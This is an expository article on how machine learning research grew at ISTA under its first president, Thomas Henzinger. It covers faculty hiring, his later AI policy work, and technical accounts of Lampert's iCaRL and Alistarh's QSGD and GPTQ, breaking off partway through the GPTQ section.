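# Thomas Henzinger and the Building of Machine Learning and AI Research at ISTA

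## How ISTA chose its professors, and what Henzinger said he wanted

The Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) is a publicly funded research institute in Klosterneuburg, near Vienna. It awards its own doctorates and does basic research in the natural sciences, mathematics and computer science. The Austrian parliament passed its founding law on 19 May 2006, and the campus opened in June 2009 with 37 employees and four research groups. In October 2025, according to ISTA (2025), it had about 1,300 employees, including about 90 professors. Until 2022 the institute was called IST Austria, a name that still appears on many of its documents.

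Thomas Henzinger, a computer scientist born in Linz in 1962, was ISTA's first president, from September 2009 to the end of 2022. He took his doctorate at Stanford in 1991, taught at Cornell and the University of California, Berkeley, was a director at the Max Planck Institute for Computer Science in Saarbrücken, and came to ISTA from EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne. He works in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying what a system must do and proving that it does so. His HyTech program was the first to do this kind of checking for systems that mix digital steps with continuous change, such as a heater that software switches on and off as the temperature drifts. He kept a research group at ISTA while he was president.

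During Henzinger's presidency, ISTA also gained a group of researchers in machine learning, which means building programs by fitting them to data instead of writing their rules by hand. Many of these programs are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical units whose weights are set by training. Christoph Lampert joined ISTA in 2010 and Dan Alistarh in 2017, and Henzinger's own group worked with Krishnendu Chatterjee's on proving properties of neural networks. How much of this was due to Henzinger depends first on how much say ISTA's president had over appointments.

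### From application to permanent post

ISTA begins hiring professors with an open call, which names broad areas and may not specify the number of posts. IST Austria's *Professor or Assistant Professor (Tenure Track) Positions*, published when the institute had 40 research groups, invited applications from life scientists, particularly in molecular life sciences, genetics, genomics and bioinformatics. It offered several positions, each with a start-up package and guaranteed annual funding.

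A team in the administration runs the next stage. According to a recent ISTA job advertisement, *Life Science Expert for Scientific Recruitment & Evaluations*, the team's duties include assessing applications and coordinating candidates' visits and recruiting symposia. While he was president, Henzinger also took a direct part. In ISTA's farewell article *From the Ground Up* (2022), Georg Schneider, ISTA's managing director, recalled how much time Henzinger put into each recruitment, asking experts for their opinions and "interrogating every detail of an application".

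The president could not make an offer based on that work alone. Every appointment and promotion goes before the Professorial Committee, which consists of professors from several disciplines, some from ISTA and some from outside. IST Austria's *Auf einen Blick 2019* (2019) explains that one of the committee's main tasks is to authorise the president to make a candidate an offer.

Many professors hired this way start on the tenure track, a fixed-term professorship that becomes permanent after a successful evaluation. International experts assess the assistant professor's scientific achievements, and according to IST Austria's *Annual Report 2014* (2014) the decision is based entirely on their assessment. Here too, the committee must authorise the president before the promotion can go ahead.

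Olaf Kübler, a former president of ETH Zurich, chaired the committee. At the end of 2019 he reported that it had met 71 times since the institute was founded and had considered 117 candidates from more than 13,000 applications, so fewer than one applicant in a hundred reached the committee. ISTA had 53 professors at the time, less than half of 117, but this does not show how often the committee rejected candidates, because some candidates turned down offers and some professors hired early may have left. The same brochure, the 2014 report and IST Austria's *Auf einen Blick 2017* (2017) give yearly figures for the later steps.

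| Year | Applications | Offers | Acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,044 | 7 | 6 |
| 2017 | 1,354 | 8 | 6 |
| 2019 | 1,769 | 13 | 10 |

Applications grew by about 70 per cent in five years, and ISTA made fewer than one offer per hundred applications in each of the three years. Most candidates who received offers accepted.

Most of the selection therefore happened before the committee stage. The committee could stop a candidate, but it saw only 117 people, after nearly 13,000 others had been set aside. Schneider places Henzinger's personal effort in that earlier stage, so a president probably had the most influence there. It is less clear how much of the sifting he did himself and how much was done by the professors already in each field.

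### No list of important fields

The rules Henzinger worked under predated his presidency. In March 2006 the Federation of Austrian Industry gave three former heads of research organisations 90 days to provide advice: Haim Harari of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, Kübler of ETH Zurich and Hubert Markl of the Max Planck Society in Germany. They delivered *Recommended Steps towards the Establishment of the Institute of Science and Technology* (Harari, Kuebler and Markl, 2006) on 6 June. The founding law was already two and a half weeks old, so their work could not have prompted parliament to pass it, although Arnold Schmidt, a former vice chairman of ISTA's Scientific Board, later wrote in the 2014 annual report that it had. The government had also settled the site and the initial funding. The three men took both as given and recommended how to run the institute.

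Their first principle was that ISTA should choose its fields by the availability of outstanding scientists, "not according to someone's list of 'important fields'". They wrote that nobody could have foreseen that banking security and internet commerce would depend on number theory, which had long been considered useless. If planners cannot tell which basic research will matter, an institute does better to pick excellent people and let them set their own goals than to plan by subject.

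Harari and colleagues qualified this principle. They said ISTA should stay out of any field that needed expensive equipment unless it could provide the best in the world, and should avoid areas in which Austria already had outstanding groups. It should keep a "critical mass" in certain areas and not cover too many topics. They wanted the first groups to come from different disciplines but have obvious links with one another.

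By 2014 ISTA was stating the rule more bluntly. It chose fields "based solely on the availability of outstanding individuals", and pursued a research direction only if it could compete with the best in the world. The outside panel that reviewed the institute in December 2019 read the policy less strictly. In *2019 Evaluation of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (IST Austria)* (Haroche, Ball and colleagues, 2020), the panel approved of hiring a star "to some extent irrespective of the field", but added that, other things being equal, ISTA should prefer people who connected with its existing groups. It also recommended a particular field, urging ISTA to seek out promising young chemists.

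ISTA has no departments, and under its own rule no subject has a quota of chairs to fill. A field grows there one person at a time, and each person has to win the place against applicants from other subjects. ISTA can still influence which fields grow. The wording of a call affects who applies, and a preference for candidates with links to existing groups favours fields in which ISTA already has someone good. ISTA can also buy equipment for the people it recruits. In 2017 Henzinger announced an investment in cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging biological structures at nearly atomic scale, in connection with the recruitment of new professors. A president who cared about machine learning could have used any of these means without breaking the rule. Henzinger's public statements are the first place to look for evidence of whether he did.

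### What he said he wanted as president

When the board interviewed Henzinger for the job, it asked how he would want to be judged at the end of it. Kübler recalled in ISTA's farewell article that Henzinger said he would be satisfied if he consistently identified and appointed outstanding scientists. Kübler was speaking some fourteen years later, for a text written to honour Henzinger, but his account agrees with what Henzinger wrote at the time. In his first foreword, in IST Austria's *Annual Report 2009* (2009), Henzinger described himself and his colleagues as "humbly trying to implement the blueprint" of Harari, Kübler and Markl. He wrote that ISTA could match neither the history of established institutions nor the resources of the new universities in Asia, so it had to attract people as a start-up would. Austria-Forum's online encyclopedia entry, *Institute of Science and Technology*,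 includes the rest of the passage, which lists what ISTA had to offer: "an independent frontier spirit, high aspirations, and experienced founders".

His other constant aim was to make the institute larger. The plan in 2014 was for up to 90 research groups by 2026. Five years later IST Austria was arguing for at least 150, three times the number it then had, because it believed a smaller institute could not stay visible in all the main sciences. At its rate of growth then, it would reach 150 in the mid-2030s. Haroche and colleagues endorsed the figure, and in September 2021 the federal government and the province of Lower Austria signed an agreement to pay for the expansion. By then Henzinger had accepted a fourth term. In the announcement, IST Austria (2020), he said he wanted to help the institute "establish itself firmly in the international league of premier science institutions", and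 that he would leave before the term ended to return to full-time research.

Henzinger did not mention artificial intelligence in his forewords for 2014, 2017 or 2019. In the foreword for 2017, the year Alistarh was appointed, he named the fields that the six newly recruited professors would strengthen: chemistry, experimental solid-state and optical physics, theoretical biophysics and structural biology. The rest of the 2017 brochure does include training computers to identify images among the questions that ISTA's computer scientists were working on, and the 2019 brochure includes problems of scale in machine learning. But these entries are part of a survey of the whole institute, alongside sustainable cryptocurrencies and the animation of water waves.

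No statement has been found from 2009 to 2022 in which Henzinger made AI or machine learning a goal for ISTA. The evidence is limited to three forewords and a few announcements from those thirteen years, and an interview with Der Standard, Die Presse or the broadcaster ORF could still contain one. Without such a statement, there is no basis for crediting him with an AI programme. He said he wanted more good scientists, whatever their field.

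### What he has said about AI since

After leaving the presidency, Henzinger began to speak about AI policy for Austria as a whole. In December 2023 he became the first chair of a new twelve-member council that advises the federal government on research, technology and innovation (ISTA, 2023). The council replaced two older bodies and is now called FORWIT, the Austrian Council for Sciences, Technology and Innovation.

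On 7 October 2024 he and Horst Bischof, who chaired the government's AI Advisory Board, signed a two-page list of demands to the next federal government. FORWIT's *Empfehlung für die Schaffung von Rahmenbedingungen zur optimalen Entwicklung und Nutzung* (2024) starts from the observation that none of the leading AI companies is European. Opportunities should stand in the foreground, the two bodies wrote, with risks addressed accordingly. They made seven recommendations:

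1. Rewrite the national AI strategy completely, so that it covers large language models, and agree a concrete plan with all the ministries for carrying it out.
2. Create a state secretariat for digitalisation to coordinate AI policy within the government.
3. Found an independent national competence centre for AI, to train staff in public and private organisations and give them access to powerful hardware.
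4. Use recent cryptographic techniques in the national data strategy, so that data can serve for training AI without exposing the people it describes. The example given is differential privacy, which adds carefully measured random noise to results.
5. Take part in every European AI initiative, and be a key player from the start if Europe builds a "CERN for AI".
6. Persuade global AI companies to open research centres in Austria, as Zurich and Munich have done.
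7. Protect public trust in basic institutions, guard against hybrid threats, and support a varied press and a public able to judge it.

None of the seven mentions ISTA. The nearest any of them comes to Henzinger's old job is the sixth, and that concerns companies.

His best-known phrase on regulation comes from the same month. In FORWIT's *AI*, the press release on the recommendations, Henzinger asked that member states apply the EU's AI Act in a uniform and targeted way, "i.e. without excessive restrictions". The Act had come into force that August, and each country still had to decide how to implement it. He objected to the 27 governments each adding their own rules to the Act, but did not ask for its repeal. The signed recommendations call only for uniform and effective implementation and do not mention restrictions.

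Parts of the list have since come about. Henzinger and Bischof welcomed Austria's new AI Factory, which gives researchers and companies computing power and training. In FORWIT's *AI Factory Austria*, Bischof said the factory's hub contained key elements of the competence centre they had asked for. Henzinger also called again for a new national AI agenda. The government later agreed to replace its 2021 strategy, and in 2026 a FORWIT working group published a policy brief meant to inform the new one.

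Six people wrote that brief, including Henzinger and Bischof. FORWIT's *AI Agenda Austria*, the council's summary of it, lists three aims: AI competence at every level of education, a productive and technologically independent European economy, and a public administration renewed with the help of AI. It also calls for Austria to present itself abroad as a "Trusted AI Jurisdiction", with binding rules and a certification system to ensure that AI systems are lawful, ethical and technically robust. This is compatible with the warning of 2024, because Henzinger had objected to countries piling up restrictions of their own, and companies can plan around a settled set of rules that leads to a certificate. Certifying that a system is robust is also close to his own research on verification, though nothing indicates which of the six proposed the idea. It is also unclear who led the group. The summary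 names the computer scientist Johanna Pirker as its head, while FORWIT's *AI Agenda Austria* page for the working group lists Henzinger as chair.

### Credit for the hiring

Henzinger did well by the measure he gave the board. When he stepped down, 58 of ISTA's 75 professors had received a grant from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual researchers in open competition. Many institutions treat its grants as a mark of quality. The 2019 panel put ISTA's success rate with ERC proposals at 47 per cent, the highest of any European institution. This measure calls for some caution, because a third of the federal operating money depended on performance, including how much outside funding ISTA raised, which gave the institute a financial reason to hire people who win grants.

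Angelika Amon, a cancer researcher at MIT who sat on ISTA's Scientific Board, wrote in the 2019 brochure that the institute's success was due above all to Henzinger, who had recruited a series of exceptional young scientists. Claus Raidl, chair of the Board of Trustees, said he had never seen anyone grasp the important points of a candidate's research in other disciplines as well as Henzinger did. The province of Lower Austria (Land Niederösterreich) also gave Henzinger a large share of the credit in *Martin Hetzer wird ab 1. Jänner 2023 neuer Präsident des IST Austria* (2022).

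Nearly all of this praise appeared in ISTA's own publications, in an anniversary year or at a farewell. The province is one of the institute's two public funders. Some of those who praised him were also judging their own work. Harari led the search that found Henzinger, Kübler helped write the rules and then chaired the committee that applied them, and Raidl's board appointed Henzinger four times.

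The 2019 panel was more independent. Its seven members included two Nobel laureates and a Turing Award winner, and although ISTA's board commissioned the review, the founding law requires one every four years. Haroche and colleagues commended Henzinger for leading the institute through rapid growth "with vision, energy, and conviction". But they attributed its success to its researchers, the right choices by its management, and the right initial vision. Henzinger acknowledged in 2009 that this vision came from Harari, Kübler and Markl.

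Money was also a large part of ISTA's appeal to candidates. A first agreement between the federal government and Lower Austria, made in 2006, covered the years to 2016, and after a favourable evaluation in 2011 the two governments extended it to 2026. For the whole period from 2007, the federal government promised up to €1.28 billion for operations, two thirds of it guaranteed, and the province promised €510 million for buildings and upkeep. Few new institutes can show a candidate a twenty-year budget, and this one allowed ISTA to offer guaranteed annual funding to people with other choices. Henzinger inherited the first agreement, but he has a better claim to credit for the third, which runs from 2027 to 2036 and is worth up to €3.3 billion. Schneider, who went with him to see the science minister, remembered him defending every aspect of his plans "ferociously".

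Others recruited for ISTA before Henzinger did. Nick Barton, an evolutionary biologist from Edinburgh and the institute's first professor, arrived in 2008, when Harari and an executive committee of the board were still doing the president's work. IST Austria (2009) dates Henzinger's involvement in the committee's decisions from his appointment that December. But only four groups were on campus when it opened the following June, so nearly all of the 75 professors under contract at the end of 2022 had received their offers from him.

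## Christoph Lampert's appointment in 2010 and the machine learning faculty that followed

Henzinger announced Christoph Lampert's appointment as an assistant professor on 22 March 2010, just under seven months after becoming president. The same morning, he announced the appointments of three life scientists: Sylvia Cremer in evolutionary biology, Michael Sixt in cell biology and Peter Jonas in neuroscience. The four appointments raised the number of professors to 11, according to IST Austria (2010). Lampert started on 1 April, but the others were experimentalists and had to wait for ISTA's first laboratory building, due that autumn.

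The announcement gave Lampert's field only as computer science. He had taken a doctorate in mathematics at Bonn and worked at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in Kaiserslautern. In 2007 he moved to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, where he headed the computer vision laboratory in Bernhard Schölkopf's group. Computer vision is the attempt to make programs recognise what is in a picture. Lampert's online CV, ISTA's *Christoph H. Lampert*, lists three prizes from 2008, all for papers on finding objects in images. His short courses from those years were mostly on kernel methods, which classify a new example by comparing it with known ones through a similarity function chosen in advance.

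Neural networks became dominant in computer vision only after autumn 2012, when a network built at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin. ISTA hired Lampert in 2010, before this shift, when he was already a prizewinner in the field. His later importance for AI at ISTA depended on his adapting to the new methods.

In June 2012, a few months before the Toronto result, Lampert won an ERC Starting Grant of €1.5 million over five years. The project rested on the idea that a vision program needs background knowledge about the world, and that the most practical way to supply it is to let the program keep learning from the images it receives, which IST Austria (2012) called life-long visual learning. In his congratulations, Henzinger spoke about the grant rather than the subject, describing ERC grants as "a yardstick for measuring research excellence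 in Europe". ISTA made Lampert a full professor in April 2015, five years after he arrived.

### Learning new classes without forgetting the old

The grant helped to pay for iCaRL, a method for teaching a neural network new categories one batch at a time. Ordinarily, if a programmer trains a network on cats and dogs, and then only on buses and lorries, the second round overwrites the weights it used to recognise the animals. Researchers have called this catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s. Keeping every old picture and retraining from scratch would avoid it, but the storage and computation needed would grow with every new class.

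In *iCaRL*, Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) set three conditions for class-incremental learning. The program must learn from a stream in which different classes appear at different times, be able to distinguish all the classes seen so far at any moment, and keep its memory and computation bounded or growing very slowly. Lampert was the senior author, and the group presented the work at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in 2017.

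iCaRL uses the network mainly to turn a picture x into a feature vector φ(x), a list of numbers that should be similar for similar pictures. It also stores a small set of old pictures, called exemplars. The total number K is fixed and the classes share it equally, so that after t classes each has m = K/t exemplars. In the main experiments K was 2,000. That gives 200 pictures per class after 10 classes, 100 after 20, and 20 once the network has met all 100. The dataset, CIFAR-100, has 500 training pictures in each class, so by the end iCaRL retains 4 per cent of them.

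When a class arrives, the program chooses its exemplars by first averaging the feature vectors of all its training pictures. It picks the picture closest to that average, then keeps adding whichever picture brings the average of the chosen ones nearest to the average of the whole class. This produces a ranked list whose first pictures represent the class reasonably well, however short the list becomes. When new classes arrive and each class's share falls from 200 pictures to 100, the program deletes the last 100 and doesn't need the discarded training data to decide which to drop.

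To classify a new picture, iCaRL averages the feature vectors of each class's exemplars to get a mean μ(y) for every class y, then chooses the class with the smallest distance ‖φ(x) − μ(y)‖. An ordinary network would use its output layer, which has a separate set of weights for each class. Every update changes φ but leaves the weights for old classes fitted to feature vectors from the earlier φ. iCaRL avoids this problem by recalculating the means from the stored pictures with the current φ.

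The remaining part is the distillation loss, which limits how far φ can drift. Before each update, the program records the current network's score, between 0 and 1, for each training picture and each old class. It then trains on the new pictures and the exemplars together. For every picture and class, the training penalty is −[q log g + (1 − q) log(1 − g)], where g is the network's output and q is the target. For a new class, q is 1 if the picture belongs to it and 0 otherwise. For an old class, q is the recorded score. The penalty is smallest when g equals q, so training on a picture of a bus pushes the "bus" output towards 1 while holding the "cat" and "dog" outputs where they were.

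Rebuffi and colleagues tested the classifier after every batch on all the classes introduced so far, and averaged the results. With ten classes in each batch, iCaRL scored 64.1 per cent on CIFAR-100. The best rival, an adaptation of an earlier method called Learning without Forgetting, used distillation but stored no pictures, and scored 44.4 per cent. They also removed parts of iCaRL to see which ones mattered.

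| Classes per batch | iCaRL | Without distillation | With the output layer instead of class means | Learning without Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.0 | 57.6 | 36.6 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 61.2 | 57.9 | 50.9 | 32.6 |
| 10 | 64.1 | 59.9 | 59.3 | 44.4 |
| 20 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 65.6 | 54.4 |
| 50 | 68.6 | 65.3 | 68.2 | 64.5 |

Classifying by class means helps most when there are many small updates. With two classes per batch, the network trains in 50 rounds, and classifying with the output layer instead lowers accuracy by about 20 points. Distillation doesn't help in that setting but adds three or four points in the others. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the good results mainly to the stored images.

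The same network trained on all 100 classes at once reached 68.6 per cent. iCaRL's 64.1 is an average that includes the early rounds, when there were only 10 or 20 classes to choose from, so the difference between the two figures understates the gap. Accuracy after the last batch is a better comparison. *Reducing Class-wise Confusion for Incremental Learning with Disentangled Manifolds* (2025) reports a new run of iCaRL with 20 exemplars per class and almost the same average, 64.4 per cent, but an accuracy of only 49.5 per cent after the last batch. In *CIFNet* (2025) the corresponding figures are 61.5 and 40.8.

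Newer methods have also overtaken iCaRL. *CIFNet* includes results for three, DER, MEMO and RMM-FOSTER, which beat it on every dataset tested. Other researchers have questioned the small memory budgets used in such comparisons. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) describes 20 exemplars per class as a common setting and examines what happens when memory is plentiful, with budgets of up to all 500 pictures. Once the store exceeds 16 per cent of the data, its method, which works on the network's weights, beats every rival that does not enlarge the network.

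Research has also moved towards storing no pictures at all, which Rebuffi and colleagues had named as future work because privacy may forbid keeping the originals. This is now a field of its own, and *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) compares a new method with ten earlier ones. iCaRL is out of date as a way of training networks, but researchers still use it as a baseline. They also still use the average over batches that Rebuffi and colleagues proposed when the field had no agreed test.

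### The turn to trustworthy machine learning

By the end of 2019, Lampert was now describing his group's work as a search for ways to make machine learning more controllable, accountable and trustworthy. He said that basic science had to explain "not only what modern machine learning systems are doing, but also why". ELLIS (2025) lists the group's current aims as robustness, fairness and privacy, with lifelong learning also an interest.

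The doctoral theses follow the same course. ISTA's *Machine Learning and Computer Vision Group* page lists Nikola Konstantinov's 2022 thesis on robustness and fairness and two theses from 2025. Bernd Prach's is about image classifiers whose output can never change by more than their input does, which makes it hard to cause errors with small alterations to a picture. Jonny Scott's is about federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without sharing their data.

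A theoretical result from 2025 concerns why neural collapse occurs. Papyan and colleagues described and named this pattern in 2020, which tends to appear late in training in networks that classify well. The feature vectors of each class shrink towards a single point, the points for different classes move as far apart as geometry allows, and the weights of the output layer line up with them. Theorists soon proved that this arrangement was optimal, but in a simplified model where the feature vectors could take any value. A real network has to compute them from its data, so critics doubted that the proofs carried over.

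Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, studied two widely used kinds of network. ResNets are common in image recognition, and transformers are the basis of today's language models. Training in their setting minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights. They proved that if the network is deep enough, every optimal solution is approximately collapsed, and that these solutions get closer to perfect collapse as layers are added.

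A rough calculation shows why depth helps. Each block in these networks adds a correction to the previous block's output. If L blocks contribute equally to moving the feature vectors into place, each needs weights of about 1/L, and the squared weights add up to about L × 1/L² = 1/L. In a very deep network, the penalty for putting the vectors anywhere is therefore close to zero, as the simplified model had assumed. This calculation works for blocks with one linear layer, but with two the total no longer vanishes, and the theorem requires λ to shrink as the network gets deeper.

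The proof assumes classes of equal size and does not show that training will find the optimal solutions it describes, although the collapse did increase with depth in experiments on image datasets. In a perfectly collapsed network, the output layer and the nearest class mean always pick the same class, so the difference that iCaRL exploited would disappear, but a network that keeps receiving new classes does not settle into that state.

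### From one group to a faculty

Marco Mondelli, the third author, has his own group at ISTA. He joined as an assistant professor in September 2019 to work on machine learning and wireless communication, after a doctorate at EPFL and two years at Stanford. IST Austria (2019) presented him as one of four new professors that year, alongside a neuroscientist and two physicists. Like Lampert, he arrived with researchers from other fields and not as part of a drive for AI. Alistarh had by then been at ISTA for two years.

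Three months later, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS) chose ISTA as one of its first 17 units, along with the Johannes Kepler University in Linz. Machine learning researchers had founded the network in December 2018 to keep leading work in Europe. The announcement by IST Austria (2019) quotes Lampert and his counterpart in Linz, Sepp Hochreiter, but not Henzinger. ELLIS credits Lampert with starting the Vienna unit, and he is still its director.

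The unit began with six professors and had eight by November 2024, according to ISTA's *ELLIS* (2024). Not all came to ISTA for machine learning in the narrow sense. Vladimir Kolmogorov works on optimisation, and Matthew Robinson builds statistical models of medical records. Three of the eight took up their posts after Henzinger's presidency ended. Martin Hetzer, a molecular biologist from the Salk Institute in California, succeeded him.

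| Professor | Start at ISTA | President at the start | President at the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph Lampert | April 2010 | Henzinger | Henzinger |
| Dan Alistarh | 2017 | Henzinger | Henzinger |
| Marco Mondelli | September 2019 | Henzinger | Henzinger |
| Monika Henzinger | March 2023 | Hetzer | Henzinger |
| Francesco Locatello | 2023 | Hetzer | Not certain |
| Alex Bronstein | October 2024 | Hetzer | Almost certainly Hetzer |

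ISTA's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) lists Monika Henzinger among eight new professors who had signed contracts by the end of 2022. Her offer therefore dates from the presidency of her husband, Thomas Henzinger. Neither ISTA's profile of her in the report nor its later interview with her mentions whether he took part in the decision. The Professorial Committee had to authorise the offer in any case, and her record did not depend on him. She had been the first head of research at Google and a professor at EPFL, and had taught at the University of Vienna since 2009. Der Standard (2021) profiled her when she won the Wittgenstein Prize, one of Austria's main research awards.

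Her field is algorithms, and her work connects to machine learning through differential privacy, the use of random noise to protect the people in a dataset. In ISTA's *Research is simply captivating* (2023), she named Lampert's group among those she hoped to work with. In 2026 Nikita Kalinin, one of Lampert's doctoral students, and Joel Daniel Andersson, a postdoc in her group, published a joint paper on training models privately.

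Locatello's appointment is harder to date. He came from Amazon Web Services and studies how AI systems can learn which events cause which, not just which occur together. ISTA's *Causal AI* (2023) introduced him that December. He is not among the eight who had signed by the end of 2022, so he probably signed under Hetzer. But ISTA made 12 offers in 2022, at least four of which had not led to a contract by the end of the year, and his could have been one of those. Bronstein, who applies machine learning to the structure of proteins, joined the faculty after a year at ISTA as a visiting professor, according to ISTA's *High-Tech Inventor to Further Machine Learning in Science* (2024), and even the visit began well after Henzinger had left office.

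The job advertisements changed too. An undated call from before the institute changed its name, IST Austria's *Assistant professor (tenure-track) and professor positions in data science*, was limited to data science and listed machine learning third, between optimisation and bioinformatics. ISTA's statement in its 2022 report that its calls had "always been independent of fields" was therefore not strictly true. In a conversation with Hetzer printed in the same report, Henzinger gave his rule for hiring as "person before area". In November 2023, under Hetzer, *Assistant Professor (tenure-track) and Professor positions in Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence* (Lampert, 2023) advertised several posts, with machine learning and AI listed first. This call was open to all areas of computer science, but it was aimed more directly at AI researchers than the earlier one.

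### Money for responsible AI

ISTA also received money specifically for AI under Hetzer's presidency. On 13 January 2026, he and Georg Schneider, the managing director, signed an agreement with Garrett Camp, a co-founder of Uber, for a €5 million donation. It was Camp's first gift to a European research institution, and ISTA (2026) said the money would support trustworthy AI that benefits society.

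ISTA used it to set up the Responsible AI Program, which pays for doctoral students, postdocs and interns working on fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. A committee of experts from inside and outside the institute chooses the projects. ISTA's *Camp Donation* (2026) named the first four postdocs in July. Andersson is developing ways to train models on sensitive data that use less memory and don't expose the data. Valentino Maiorca, in Locatello's group, wants to find out which parts of a large model are needed for a given input, so that the rest can be skipped. Marco Pegoraro, in Bronstein's group, is studying why programs that predict protein structures sometimes assign high confidence to wrong predictions.

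The fourth, Filip Cano, works for Thomas Henzinger, who had returned to full-time research. Cano's project is to supervise running AI systems and correct unsafe or unfair decisions. Henzinger benefits from the programme as a professor but did not direct it. The other three postdocs belong to groups whose leaders joined ISTA after his presidency ended.

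## Dan Alistarh's appointment in 2017 and research on efficient AI

Dan Alistarh started at ISTA as an assistant professor on 1 September 2017. Henzinger had announced the appointment a year earlier, along with the appointments of a neuroscientist, a mathematician and two physicists. IST Austria (2016) introduced Alistarh as a theoretical computer scientist working on large-scale distributed systems, in which many processors share one task. His listed interests did not include machine learning, but they did include a related topic, "optimization for large-scale data analytics". Henzinger said the five newcomers would "further broaden our research portfolio".

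Alistarh had already begun working on machine learning by then. In Red Hat Research Quarterly's *Finding the next breakthrough*, he told Nir Shavit, his former postdoctoral adviser at MIT, that around 2006 he had been offered a doctoral place in Montreal in the group of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. The group's projects sounded "very fishy" to him, and he went to EPFL to study how quickly processors can coordinate with one another. He returned to neural networks at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, where he worked from 2014 to 2016. The company's speech researchers were training networks on several GPUs at once, the graphics chips that do most AI computation, and exchanging data between the chips slowed the training badly. By his own account, Alistarh was one of the few people who understood both the learning algorithm and the coordination problem.

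He spent the following year at ETH Zurich on a Swiss fellowship. The main paper from the Microsoft work went online in October 2016, a month after Henzinger's announcement. ISTA therefore hired a specialist in distributed computing who was already applying it to neural networks, but it is not known whether that helped him get the position.

Alistarh moved much further into machine learning at ISTA. In July 2018 he won an ERC Starting Grant of about €1.5 million for ScaleML, a project to speed up training by spreading it over more processors. The project ran from March 2019 to February 2024. IST Austria's *ERC Starting Grant for Dan Alistarh* (2018) gives his group's name as Distributed Algorithms and Systems. It is now the Deep Algorithms and Systems Lab, and ISTA describes its aim as making AI much cheaper to train and run. He also continued to work on distributed algorithms. The 47 publications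 in ISTA's *Elastic Coordination for Scalable Machine Learning* include proofs about how networked processors elect a leader, as well as methods for compressing language models. ISTA promoted him to professor in 2022, Henzinger's last year as president.

### Sending gradients with fewer bits

Programmers usually train a neural network by stochastic gradient descent. The program takes a small random batch of data and calculates the gradient, which lists how fast the error would rise or fall as each weight increases. It then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. To speed this up, K processors can each keep a copy of the weights x and work on their own share of the data. At each step they send one another their gradients g₁ to g_K and all make the same update, x ← x − (η/K)(g₁ + … + g_K), where η is the step size.

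Sending gradients between processors is slow because a gradient contains one number for every weight in the network. AlexNet, an image recognition network, has 62 million weights, so at 32 bits per number every processor has to send each of the others 248 MB at every step. When Alistarh, Grubic and colleagues trained it on 16 GPUs for *QSGD* (2016), communication took more than 80 per cent of the time. Engineers had already tried sending only the sign of each number, which often worked, but nobody had proved that training would still converge.

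QSGD uses quantization, which means storing numbers with fewer bits, and comes with such a proof. The program divides every number in the gradient by the length of the whole vector, so that all the sizes lie between 0 and 1, and splits that range into s equal intervals. It then rounds each size at random to the level just above or below, with the nearer one more likely. With s = 4, for example, it rounds a size of 0.6 up to 0.75 with probability 0.4 and down to 0.5 with probability 0.6, so the average is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. Ordinary rounding would give 0.5 every time. Over thousands of steps, errors in the same direction can disrupt training, while random errors tend to cancel out.

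This compression adds variance, or noise, to the gradient. For a gradient of n numbers, the expected squared error is at most min(n/s², √n/s) times the gradient's squared length. Using fewer levels reduces the bits sent per step but makes each step noisier, so training takes more steps. With s = √n, the variance at most doubles, and the program needs about 2.8 bits per number because it gives the shortest codes to small values, which are the most common. Even if training then takes twice as many steps, total traffic falls by a factor of 32/(2 × 2.8), or about 5.7. Alistarh and colleagues also showed that this trade-off is close to a mathematical limit, because any method that keeps the added variance constant must send a number of bits proportional to n.

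In practice they used 4 or 8 bits per number. Using 4 bits cut AlexNet's communication time on 16 GPUs to a quarter and made each pass through the data 2.5 times faster. Accuracy was 60.05 per cent, compared with 59.50 per cent at full precision. A deeper network, ResNet-152, lost about a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy at 8 bits. Using 2 bits lowered accuracy by between one and two points.

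ISTA can take little credit for QSGD. Three of its five inventors, including Alistarh, did part of the work at Microsoft, although he had joined ISTA by the time they presented it at the NeurIPS conference in December 2017. ScaleML built on the same insight, that training tolerates noise and processors need not exchange exact values. The original problem has since eased because NVIDIA, the leading GPU maker, bought the networking company Mellanox and gave its chips far faster connections. Alistarh told Red Hat Research Quarterly that in most cases gradients sent between two GPUs no longer need to be compressed. By then his attention had shifted to the weights.

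### GPTQ and the memory problem

A language model with 175 billion weights, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, takes up 350 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. At 4 bits it takes up 87.5 GB, and at 3 bits about 66 GB. In 2022 a top GPU, NVIDIA's A100, had 80 GB of memory, so running such a model at 16 bits per weight required at least five of them.

The simplest way to compress a trained model is to round each weight to the nearest of a fixed set of values (16 at 4 bits). This worked well at 8 bits but badly below that. More careful methods existed, but they would have taken weeks on a very large model. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, October 2022) introduced a method that took about four hours. Elias Frantar was Alistarh's doctoral student, and two of the four authors were at ETH Zurich.

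GPTQ rounds the network's weights one layer at a time. A layer multiplies its inputs X by a matrix of weights W, and the aim is to find rounded weights Ŵ that minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖², the squared error in the layer's output. To get typical inputs, Frantar and colleagues ran 128 passages of web text through the model. Individual weights may change quite a lot, as long as the layer's output stays nearly the same.

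The program rounds one column of W, then adjusts all the columns it has not yet rounded to make up for the error. In each row, after rounding the weight w_q to quant(w_q), it changes the remaining weights by

δ = −[(w_q − quant(w_q)) / (H⁻¹)_qq] · (H⁻¹)_:,q

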